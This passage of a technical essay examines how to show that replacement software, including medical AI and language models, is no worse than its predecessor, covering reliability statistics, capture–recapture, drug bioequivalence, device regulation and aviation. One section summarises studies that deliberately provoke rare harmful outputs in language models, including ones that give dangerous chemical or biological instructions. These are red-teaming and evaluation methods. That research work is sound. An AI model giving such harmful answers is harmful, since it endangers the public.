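Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the software runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the software therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million.

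Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Each fix may also introduce a new fault.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Image-reading software arguably qualifies, since a computer could read 30,000 X-rays quickly. But the hospital lacks enough X-rays with a known answer. If it sees 200 collapsed lungs a year, collecting 30,000 takes 150 years.

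Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is less pessimistic, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that people cite them for a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, which they never proposed. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can afford to collect. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt is then whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

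Other evidence can strengthen the prior belief, but usually not by much. Suppose that all eight of a vendor's earlier products met their safety target. Littlewood and Strigini start from no opinion and put the chance that the next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes out of n, which here is 90%. That is far below the confidence that a one-in-a-billion target requires. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

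### What the old system's years of service prove

A service record is a long test under real conditions. If the old system has handled 300,000 cases without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

Once a system is in use, its outputs can rarely be checked against known correct answers. If a hospital's software misses a collapsed lung and the patient goes to another hospital the next day, nobody records the miss. A lack of reported failures can therefore provide very little evidence about a kind of failure that nobody would have noticed. Any update also restarts the count of cases, at least in part, because the earlier cases were handled by a different version.

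The new system has no such record, but an organisation may still have reason to believe that it is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how unreliable the new system could be given that belief. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 uses, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one fails no more often. The highest probability of failure on a given use consistent with those beliefs is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or about 10%, because the new system might fail every time in the remaining 10% of possibilities.

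A few tests remove most of that pessimism. In a variant where the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst-case expected rate for the new one starts at 11%. It drops to 0.5% after ten tests without a failure and to 0.104% after 1,000. More testing can't bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has never claimed that either system has a failure rate below that.

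There is a tempting shortcut, which is to take everything known about the old system's failure rate as the starting belief about the new one and then update it with the new system's test results. This seems cautious if the new system is certainly no worse. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic. In one of their examples, the expected failure rate before testing is about 1,000 per million uses:

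| Clean tests of the new system | Expected failures per million, by the shortcut | Worst case consistent with "no worse" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

Suppose the old system might fail once in 100 uses. A system with that failure rate would almost never pass 10,000 tests without a failure, so a clean record all but rules it out. But if the new system is better in this scenario and fails once in 4,000 uses, it would pass all 10,000 tests about 8% of the time. The scenario therefore remains possible after a clean record, which keeps the expected failure rate up.

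The figures improve a lot if the assessor has grounds to think that the old system might contain no faults. In the variant with the 0.1% floor, a 50% belief that it has none lowers the worst case after 10,000 clean tests from 1,000 failures per million to 37. An assessor might be able to defend that belief for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but could not for X-ray software with known misses.

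Littlewood and colleagues know of no one who has quantified their confidence that a replacement is no worse than the system it replaces. Even a replacement known for certain to be no worse could fail in cases the old system handled, because "no worse" here refers to the average failure rate.

### Kinds of failure not yet seen

The rule of three applies when a test shows no failures. When it shows some, they are also evidence about the failures still to come. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to use that evidence as wartime codebreakers, and Good published the method in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

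chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / failures seen in total

Suppose the new system misses 40 of the hospital's 1,000 collapsed lungs, and a radiologist sorts the misses by apparent cause. Chest tubes account for 14, skin folds for 11 and badly positioned patients for 9. The other six each have a cause of their own. The estimate is 6/40, so about 15% of future misses, or about 6 in every 1,000 collapsed lungs, should have a cause that isn't on the list.

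This works because each of the 40 misses can be compared with the other 39 as if it had come last. Six have a cause that appears in none of the others, so the share with a new cause is 6/40. The chance that the next miss has a new cause should be about the same.

Six is a small count, so the true figure could easily be 10% or 25%. The estimate also depends on how the radiologist sorts the misses. If the radiologist splits "chest tubes" into narrower groups, more groups will contain a single miss and the estimate will rise. The estimate is a probability and doesn't measure harm, so the unseen kinds of miss could be trivial or fatal.

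### Estimating what both systems miss

A hospital that compares two AI systems might hope to use the overlap between the cases they catch to estimate how many both miss. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish they catch are marked, then about a fifth of the fish in the pond are marked, so the pond holds about 500. With two AI systems, the cases each system finds count as one catch.

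The Norwegian mammography data make a good test of it, because doctors later found the cancers that both versions of the software had missed. Of the 200 interval cancers that Larsen and colleagues studied, both versions flagged 66 with a score of 10, only the old one flagged 24 and only the new one 23. So the new version flagged 66 of the 90 cancers that the old one had flagged, or 73%. If it flags 73% of all cancers, its total of 89 implies about 121 cancers. The two versions found 113 between them, which leaves 8 that both missed. There is a shortcut to the same answer:

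shared misses ≈ (only old × only new) / both = 24 × 23 / 66 ≈ 8

The actual number was 87.

This was not bad luck with one sample. The same calculation fails on the other mammography comparisons from earlier sections:

| Cancers | Both flag | Only old system | Only new system | Predicted shared misses | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, interval cancers | 66 | 24 | 23 | 8 | 87 |
| Norway, screen-detected cancers | 631 | 11 | 58 | 1 | 37 |
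| Denmark, first reader and Lunit program | about 1,058 | about 233 | about 234 | 52 | about 508 |
| South Korea, radiologists and software | 205 | 38 | 66 | 12 | 145 |

Capture–recapture assumes that a cancer the old version missed is no harder for the new version than any other. In Norway, the two versions tended to miss the same cancers. The new version flagged 73% of the interval cancers that the old one had flagged, but only 21% of those the old one had missed.

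The figures fit a simple model in which 121 of the cancers left some trace on the mammogram, each version had a 74% chance of flagging any one of those, and the other 79 left nothing to see. Both versions would then miss about 8 of the visible cancers and all 79 of the invisible ones, or 87 in all. (The real data can't be this tidy, since some of the flags were probably due to chance.) Capture–recapture estimated the number of visible cancers well enough, but it can't count cases that neither system is able to catch. Its result is best treated as a minimum, and isn't reliable even as that if the two systems are good at opposite things. Finding the shared misses requires a source of answers that depends on neither system, such as two years of follow-up.

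Software engineers made the same mistake with backup programs. Their idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a critical program and let the versions vote. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if one version fails on an input, the input is probably a difficult one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. The same explanation fits the mammograms.

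A long test with no joint failures doesn't establish that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

### Provoking rare failures

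Testers can deliberately look for failures that are too rare to turn up by themselves. Mechanical engineers overload a part, and if it survives twice the normal load, they can be fairly sure it will survive the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this reasoning applies to software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. A stress test with blurred or mislabelled X-rays is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't show how often those faults will matter, because the tester chose the cases for their difficulty.

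Some newer methods provoke failures and still estimate how often they would normally occur. One is importance sampling, in which the tester samples from a distorted source where failures are common, then gives each failure less weight the more the distortion raised its probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method to harmful answers. The researchers sample from a version of a language model made unsafe by adjusting its internal activity, then correct for the change. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given question, whereas the rule of three would require 30,000 answers with no failures to set an upper bound at that level. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

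*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It searches for rare failures in steps. If the failure is an absurdly long answer, for example, the tester sends random prompts, keeps the tenth with the longest answers, and generates variations on them that produce answers at least as long. The tester then keeps the worst tenth of those and repeats the process. Three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues found severe cases in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

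The method is limited because a program assembles its prompts from word fragments by a fixed random procedure. Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They propose the method for comparing candidate models on the same prompts, which is closer to what someone replacing a model wants. But the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution, so I do not expect a ranking on artificial prompts to settle which model is safer on a hospital's own prompts.

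### Forecasting from the riskiest cases in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from the queries tested to a larger number of queries. A language model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when sent the same words again. Each query therefore has some probability, often tiny, of producing the bad behaviour, and the tester can measure it even if no failure has occurred. The highest of these probabilities, p, rises as the number of queries grows, and −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

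Here is how that works with invented numbers:

| Queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% | Forecast |

In a test of 1,000 queries, even the riskiest one almost always gets a safe answer. Jones and colleagues fit a trend to the ten riskiest queries in that test and forecast that, among 100,000 queries, the riskiest will get an unsafe answer more than a third of the time.

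They tried this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, the smallest of which was 100 queries, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of up to tenfold in either direction is tolerable for an early warning, but it is a lot when comparing an old model with its replacement, because two such errors could hide a large difference between them.

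All of this assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, and that the test is big enough to include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They measured risk as the chance that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the riskiest of another 2,050. This can happen when a rare type of prompt is missing from the test, because the line then describes only the other types.

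Schwarzer and Niekum address this by retraining the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60. A customer can't retrain a vendor's model but can run the same check by making a forecast from a small part of the logged queries, then testing whether the riskiest of the rest are as risky as forecast.

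## How do regulators of medicines and medical devices judge a substitute?

A pharmacist who substitutes a generic pill for a brand-name one faces much the same question as the fictional hospital, and a regulator answers it. The rules grew out of poisonings with digoxin, a heart drug, in the early 1970s. Schall and Endrenyi (2010) recount in *Bioequivalence* that American doctors were prescribing more generic digoxin at the time, and that a British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased the amount of drug that reached patients' blood. Nobody could have found the problem by reading the label, because the tablets still contained the same drug in the same dose.

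### The test for generic drugs

A generic is bioequivalent to the original if the body absorbs the drug from both at about the same rate and to about the same extent. In practice the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and devices, requires the manufacturer to prove this, even though US law words the standard as the absence of a "significant difference", which sounds like a rule that small trials pass easily.

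The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA*, final since May 2026, describes the usual trial. Healthy volunteers take a single dose of each product in random order, waiting between doses until the drug has left the body. Staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples per dose. Researchers use these to calculate each volunteer's peak drug level and total exposure (the area under the curve of drug level against time). Because everyone takes both products, the comparison is paired.

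The researchers then compute the ratio of the two products' averages, with a 90% confidence interval. The whole interval must lie between 80.00% and 125.00%, for the peak and for total exposure. This is the equivalence test with two limits from the section on margins, carried out on logarithms. The limits look lopsided, but 0.80 is 1/1.25, so the verdict is the same whichever product goes on top of the ratio. In the draft of its statistical guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the FDA bases the limits on a clinical judgement that a product outside them should not reach the market. (It issued the final version of that guidance in May 2026.)

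In two bioequivalence trials of cancer drugs in China, one product passed and the other failed. The figures for peak levels come from *Pharmacokinetic and bioequivalence evaluation of two abiraterone acetate tablets under fasting conditions* and *Bioequivalence and safety assessment of sorafenib tosylate tablets in healthy Chinese subjects*.

| | Abiraterone | Sorafenib |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak level, new product as a share of the original | 104.19% | 86.69% |
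| 90% confidence interval | 92.04% to 117.95% | 75.89% to 99.02% |
| Inside 80–125%? | Yes | No |
| Inside 90–111.11%? | No | No |

The sorafenib tablet fails because its true ratio could plausibly be as low as 76%. A trial as precise as the abiraterone one would pass only if the measured ratio fell between about 91% and 110%. A generic measured to deliver 20% less drug than the original would therefore fail such a trial, although people sometimes take the limits to allow it.

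The sorafenib researchers nevertheless declared their product bioequivalent under a special rule for highly variable drugs. Blood levels of sorafenib differ by about 40% when the same person takes the same tablet twice. With that much variation, as Schall and Endrenyi note, a product may fail a normal-sized trial against itself, just as a language model can appear to lose cases when compared with a second run of itself. The FDA therefore allows wider limits when the original drug is more variable. In the sorafenib trial, the limits were roughly 70% to 143%, although the estimated ratio still had to lie between 80% and 125%.

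I think it would be a mistake to copy this rule for language models and set a wider margin when the old model's answers vary a lot. Wider limits are tolerable for most highly variable drugs because these drugs are safe over a wide range of doses, but an AI system whose answers vary may be giving dangerous answers some of the time.

### Drugs with a narrow safe range

For some drugs, a small difference in dose or blood level can cause a life-threatening reaction or a serious treatment failure. For such drugs, European regulators narrow the limits on total exposure to 90.00% to 111.11%. The abiraterone interval would not fit within those limits, even though the two products' averages differ by only 4%.

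The FDA ties the limits to the original's variability here too. If a drug's level typically varies by 10% within one person, the limits are about 90% and 111%; if it varies by 5%, they are about 95% and 105%. Each volunteer takes both products twice, so researchers can also check whether the generic's levels fluctuate more than the original's. Under the 2022 draft, the generic should also pass the ordinary 80–125% test (Eglovitch, 2022, *FDA updates statistical approaches for assessing bioequivalence*).

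Several of the FDA's other rules would transfer well to AI. Applicants must submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including those that failed, which makes it harder to keep testing until one trial passes by luck. They can drop a volunteer's results only for a documented breach of the trial plan, such as a tablet that the volunteer didn't swallow, and not just because the numbers look odd. The FDA also asks for tests under conditions that could make two products perform differently. For many drugs, volunteers take the tablet after a high-fat breakfast of 900 to 1,000 kilocalories. Some slow-release products need a laboratory test in alcohol, which can make them release the drug too quickly.

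The FDA also chooses the product that every generic must match. This is usually the original, which guards against biocreep. If the original is no longer sold, the FDA may designate another product as the standard.

### Equivalent on average or in each patient

Suppose a new tablet raises exposure by 30% in half of patients and lowers it by 23% in the other half. The average ratio is 100%. In a trial with 45 volunteers and no other source of variation, the interval would run from about 94% to 107%, and the tablet would pass, even though no volunteer's own ratio is within 80–125%. The 15 collapsed-lung detections the hospital lost and the 15 it gained cancel out in the same way.

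The statisticians Anderson and Hauck raised this problem in 1990. They called the usual standard average bioequivalence and proposed another, individual bioequivalence, to show that a particular patient could safely switch. The hard part is measuring how much the difference between two products varies from person to person, which *Subject-by-formulation interaction in bioequivalence* (2000), by an FDA working group, defines as the subject-by-formulation interaction. A trial can separate this variation from ordinary fluctuation only if volunteers take the same product more than once.

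The FDA's 2001 guidance included the individual approach alongside the average one. Its criterion, simplified, was:

[ (difference in averages)² + interaction variance + (new product's within-person variance − original's) ] / original's within-person variance ≤ limit

All the terms use logarithms, and for drugs with little variation a constant replaced the denominator. Some patients could still be worse off under this standard. The FDA treated an interaction as important once its standard deviation reached 0.15. At that level, 13.7% of people would have a ratio outside 80–125% even if the averages were equal.

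Drug companies objected. In *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence*, the American industry's trade association accepted most of the statistics but doubted that the approach was needed or would achieve its aim. The criterion also added different quantities together, so a new product's steadier levels could offset a larger difference in averages. Critics called it a theoretical solution to a theoretical problem, because nobody had published a case of a product that passed the average test and then failed in patients. In 2003 the FDA returned to the average approach, and its 2022 draft describes the individual approach as not currently used.

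Schall and Endrenyi consider the lack of failures persuasive, since American competitors and lawyers had strong reasons to publicise one. It is good evidence against common or severe harm, but weaker evidence against slight harm to a few patients after a switch, because their doctors may adjust the dose without suspecting the tablet.

### The Levothyrox switch

In March 2017 Merck Serono changed the formulation of the French thyroid drug Levothyrox. It kept the same hormone but replaced lactose with mannitol and citric acid. The old tablet left the market, so about 2.2 million patients had to switch, which makes this the closest parallel in medicine to a vendor withdrawing an AI product.

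The new Levothyrox tablet had passed a test of averages under the narrow European limits. Within 13 months, 31,411 patients had reported adverse reactions, about 1.4% of those who switched. In *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019) used the trial data to calculate each volunteer's own ratio. Only 67 of the 204 volunteers had a ratio between 0.90 and 1.11.

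Each volunteer took each tablet only once, so differences between the tablets can't be separated from ordinary variation between doses. If a person's exposure to the same tablet typically varied by about 18% from one dose to the next, two identical tablets would produce about the same spread of ratios. Running two language models only once each gives similarly weak evidence about how they differ on particular questions. Concordet and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was not designed to test individual bioequivalence, and call their result a warning signal. In a later exchange, Concordet quotes the manufacturer as finding it "unclear how to interpret" the share of volunteers outside the range.

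Their stronger objection is to the use of healthy volunteers. The figure of 67 comes from subtracting the hormone already in each volunteer's blood before the dose. Without that correction, 170 of the 204 had ratios within the limits. Concordet and colleagues suggest that healthy thyroids made less hormone when a tablet supplied more, which evened out the totals. Many patients on Levothyrox have little or no thyroid function and can't compensate in this way. A hospital could make a similar error by testing new software only alongside expert radiologists, who would catch many of its misses, and then using it on night shifts without them.

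The cause of the reports is still in dispute. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, the media covered the launch widely, and researchers in Nice found no pharmacological reason for the surge. In the United States, *Comparative Effectiveness of Generic vs Brand-Name Levothyroxine in Achieving Normal Thyrotropin Levels* found that patients with mild thyroid disease did about equally well on generic and brand-name versions. But those patients stayed on one type, so the result does not show what happens when a patient has to switch.

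### Biosimilars and switching studies

Living cells produce biological drugs such as insulin and antibodies, and no two manufacturers' versions are exactly alike, so a copy is called a biosimilar. The US also has interchangeable biosimilars, which a pharmacist may substitute without asking the prescriber, where state law allows.

The legal test for this category comes close to the no-loss standard. As JD Supra quotes it, the product must be expected to produce the same clinical result "in any given patient". If patients take the product more than once, alternating between it and the original must also carry no greater risk than staying on the original.

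That second requirement concerns harm from switching itself, which a comparison of two products used separately can't reveal. The fear was that a patient's immune system might react to small differences between the versions and make antibodies that weaken the drug. Under guidance from 2019, manufacturers could test this in a switching study, which compared drug levels in patients who stayed on the original with those in patients who alternated between the products.

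The FDA wrote that guidance before it had reviewed any application for an interchangeable product. It later accepted 9 of the first 13 interchangeable products without the studies, according to the FDA Law Blog's *The Interchangeables Are A-Changin'*. A review by FDA researchers found no difference in deaths, serious adverse events or abandoned treatment between patients who switched and those who did not. In a 2024 draft, *Considerations in Demonstrating Interchangeability With a Reference Product*, the agency called the risk from switching "insignificant" for the biosimilars approved so far and invited manufacturers to justify interchangeability with laboratory and clinical data they already had. At a workshop in 2025, its staff reported that the feared immune problem had not appeared.

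GaBI Online's *FDA interchangeable biosimilars guidance update on revised approach to switching studies* attributes the change partly to improved laboratory tools, which detect differences between biological products more precisely than a switching study can.

Interchangeable biosimilars are still a separate legal category. Jones Day (2025), a law firm, judged that the FDA's drafts would in effect merge them with ordinary biosimilars, but these were still drafts in August 2026. *How Analytical Advances Reshape Biologic Patent Strategy* (Nellesen, 2026) reports that the FDA announced a draft strategy on interchangeable products on 18 September 2026. The FDA plans to finalize it within nine months of the end of public comments.

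The FDA relaxed its demand after years of experience with actual switches. An AI vendor can't cite that experience to justify skipping a side-by-side trial, because it comes from a different kind of product. If the AI industry recorded the outcome of each replacement, it could eventually build up similar evidence.

### Medical devices and their predicates

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the device law. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own product is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

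The 80–125% limits have no general counterpart for devices, and the predicate need not be the device that a buyer wants to replace. The predicate may have entered the market by comparison with an earlier one. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain back more than five decades from an artificial hip that its maker, DePuy, recalled in 2010. Each comparison in a chain can look reasonable while the last device has little in common with the first. Unlike with generic drugs, nobody has to compare the two.

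Problems can also pass down a chain of devices, each authorized by comparison with an earlier one (its predicate). Kadakia and colleagues, in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), found that devices were about six times as likely to undergo the most serious class of recall if a predicate had undergone one. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, which may explain part of the difference.

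An AI product's predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, often works quite differently. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced chains of predicates in 2023 and found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices went back to a device without AI. A 510(k) clearance shows the hospital that the FDA found the new X-ray software comparable to some earlier product. The new software may never have been run on the same images as the software the hospital is losing.

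European law uses equivalence more narrowly, to decide when a manufacturer may rely on clinical data from another device. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices allows this if the two devices match in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics, with no clinically significant difference in safety or performance. The regulation lists software algorithms among the technical characteristics. The manufacturer also needs sufficient access to data about the other device. For implants and the highest-risk class, relying on a competitor's device requires a contract giving continuing access to its full technical file, and few competitors are likely to sign one. A rival AI vendor will therefore usually need its own clinical evidence, but that evidence doesn't have to include a comparison with the system being replaced.

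US regulators may move further from comparison for generative AI, which writes text or produces images. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the FDA considers testing such devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, first with benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour, then with confirmation in realistic clinical conditions. Two AI systems could both pass these tests and still miss different tumours, as two doctors can. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

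### Agreement with the old test

Makers of diagnostic tests often compare a new test with an established one because nobody knows the right answer for every patient. They report the results as agreement rates. Positive percent agreement is the share of patients positive on the established test who are also positive on the new one, and negative percent agreement is the same for negative results.

The invented example with 220 people, from the FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, shows how far these rates can be from accuracy. The two tests gave these results:

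| | Existing test positive | Existing test negative |
|---|---|---|
| **New test positive** | 40 | 5 |
| **New test negative** | 4 | 171 |

Positive agreement is 40/44, or 90.9%, and negative agreement is 171/176, or 97.2%. The new test misses 13.7% of ill people, not the 9% that someone would infer by mistaking positive agreement for sensitivity. The existing test misses even more, 21.6%, but agreement rates treat its results as correct.

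Of the nine people on whom the tests disagree, the new test is right about eight, including three healthy people whom the existing test wrongly flagged. Agreement rates count all nine against it. The same example can be used to work out how a perfect test would score:

| Test compared with the existing one | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the existing test | 100% | 100% | 100% |
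| The new test | 90.9% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| A perfect test | 90.9% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

The perfect test ranks last on agreement with the existing test because it corrects all of the existing test's mistakes. A hospital that picked the software with the highest agreement would tend to pick software that repeats the old system's errors.

Agreement rates still give an upper limit on lost cases. If the new software confirms 90% of the old software's flags, at most 10% of those flags can be real cases that the new software misses.

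### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

AI developers want to update their products more often than regulators can review the updates. US law now allows a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies and can then make them without a new application. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

In a plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, describes how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. If an update fails the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. To protect against drift, Congress also barred later products from using the updated version as their predicate. They can use only the version that the FDA reviewed.

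Such a plan cannot cover a hospital's switch from one company's X-ray software to another's, because it applies only to changes a manufacturer makes to its own device. The competitor's product needs its own clearance, and no regulator requires the two companies to coordinate.

The answer is less clear when a medical product runs on an outside supplier's language model and the supplier retires it. The product keeps its name and intended use, and its manufacturer could in principle have planned for a replacement, for example by fixing a set of test cases, a margin for each important stratum and a limit on lost cases. But the manufacturer would be asking for approval of a model that may not exist yet, from a supplier that discloses little about it. Mintz lists limited visibility into third-party models among the risks that the FDA sees in generative AI devices.

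A recent proposal for gene therapy shows what such an approval would need. *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes draft guidance from October 2026 for treatments that edit a faulty gene, where different patients may need slightly different versions. The FDA would approve a range of permitted variation, and the manufacturer could usually add versions within it on laboratory data alone, but the FDA expects clinical data unless researchers understand how laboratory results predict what happens in patients. A change from one language model to another also seems to need new clinical data, at least until developers can show that their test scores predict performance in a clinic.

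The EU's AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A change of intended purpose also counts. A high-risk system then needs a new assessment. For systems that go on learning after release, changes that the provider set out in advance, and documented in the original assessment, don't count as substantial. (These rules will not apply to medical devices before August 2027 at the earliest.)

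So a planned model swap in Europe might not need a new assessment if the provider had described it closely enough, but an emergency swap after a supplier's withdrawal probably would. The Act also treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, so a hospital that connected a different model to its existing software after a withdrawal could take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

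### What the drug test has and AI lacks

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original. Once that ingredient is in the blood, its effect doesn't depend on which tablet it came from, so nearly every difference between the products has to appear in the blood level. Researchers can measure that level, and decades of experience link it to patient outcomes. Schall and Endrenyi call the inference from equal blood levels to equal effects the "fundamental bioequivalence assumption". It allows a trial with a few dozen healthy people to replace one with thousands of patients.

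Two vendors' X-ray programs share nothing equivalent to a drug's active ingredient. They may have learned from different images and respond to different features, and no single measurement captures all their differences. Their scores can't be compared the way blood levels of a drug can, because even within one product, a score of 23 can mean different things on Siemens and Philips mammography machines. The closest AI equivalent of a generic drug is the same trained model running on different hardware, where most of its answers stay the same.

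A drug's effect also usually changes gradually with the amount absorbed. A patient who absorbs 4% less will usually notice nothing, so a small difference in averages is harmless for nearly everyone. But AI systems often convert a score into a yes or no, so a small change in the score can make a system miss a collapsed lung it would otherwise have caught.

Doctors can also correct an imperfect switch between thyroid tablets by measuring a hormone in the patient's blood and adjusting that patient's dose. The hospital can adjust the new software's threshold, but the change applies to every patient, and the hospital usually learns which patients needed it only after someone has missed them.

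Regulators can approve a biosimilar even though its active ingredient is not identical to the original's, but only because chemists can now examine the molecules in great detail. According to Nellesen, the FDA has observed that such laboratory data are more likely than clinical data to reveal a difference between two products. By contrast, nobody can yet inspect two neural networks and list the X-rays on which one would detect an abnormality and the other would miss it.

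## How do aviation, rail, nuclear power and finance judge a substitute?

Regulators of aircraft, trams and reactors have no single measurement like the blood level used to compare drugs, so they mostly check, hazard by hazard, whether the new design still protects people from what the old one did. They disagree about what to do when the new design is better on one hazard and worse on another. Bank supervisors look at how hard a supplier is to replace, or at how well a model's forecasts match what later happened.

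### Aviation

An aircraft maker normally has to meet every applicable requirement in the US airworthiness rules. If a design can't meet one of them to the letter, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can still accept it by making a finding of equivalent level of safety. Under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), the maker has to ask for the finding and supply the data. FAA staff then write a memorandum that covers:

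- the requirement, and why the maker needs relief from it
- the features of the design that make the finding necessary
- the compensating features, which may be design changes, operating limits or required equipment
- how these give the protection that the requirement was meant to give

The FAA office responsible for that class of aircraft must approve the memorandum before the design gets its certificate. The memorandum, which the FAA publishes, also records what must stay in place for as long as the aircraft flies.

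When a plane's wing stalls, it loses lift, and the plane may spin, falling as it turns. The FAA required single-engine planes like the Cirrus SR20, a four-seater from the 1990s, either to resist spinning in extreme manoeuvres or to recover from a one-turn spin within one further turn. Cirrus wanted the FAA to accept a parachute that lowers the whole plane to the ground instead. *Equivalent of safety for Spin requirement* (2004), a working paper by the JAA, Europe's aviation regulators at the time, reproduces the FAA's reasoning.

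The FAA started from the purpose of the requirement, which was to give a pilot who had lost control a chance to recover. It reviewed 1,771 stall and spin accidents going back to 1972. Only 130 had happened above the height at which planes circle an airfield, and the FAA treated anything lower as unrecoverable. It then set aside planes that had passed more extensive spin tests, and accidents that involved weather. That left nine planes whose pilots could have recovered. The FAA also compared the two kinds of protection in eleven situations:

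| Plane that meets the spin requirement | Plane with the parachute | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Recovers | Training at altitude; manoeuvring high up |
| May recover | Recovers | First turn towards the runway |
| Won't recover | Recovers | Pilot disoriented while flying on instruments |
| Won't recover | May recover | Turn after take-off; last turn before landing; manoeuvring low down; aborted landing |
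| Won't recover | Won't recover | Two kinds of stall at take-off; stall in a gust at landing |

The table shows six gained cases, some shared misses and no lost cases. But "recovers" here means only that the people survive. The parachute landing damages or destroys the plane, whereas a pilot who recovers from a spin at altitude can fly home. The FAA also expected some pilots to try to save the plane and crash without using the parachute, as some military crews stay with an aircraft when they could have ejected. If a conventional plane would have recovered in the same situation, these crashes are lost cases, which the table omits.

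The count of 1,771 accidents has a weakness too, because it leaves out spins from which pilots recovered. The FAA conceded that nobody knew how many of these recoveries there were, and that accidents at altitude might be rare because planes had to meet the spin requirement.

The FAA therefore accepted the parachute only if the SR20 was also harder to get into a spin. For example, a pilot of ordinary skill had to be able to keep the wings within 15 degrees of level in a stall with the stick held fully back. The parachute had to work within the height that similar planes typically need to recover from a one-turn spin, and the FAA required pilots to use it whenever they lost control.

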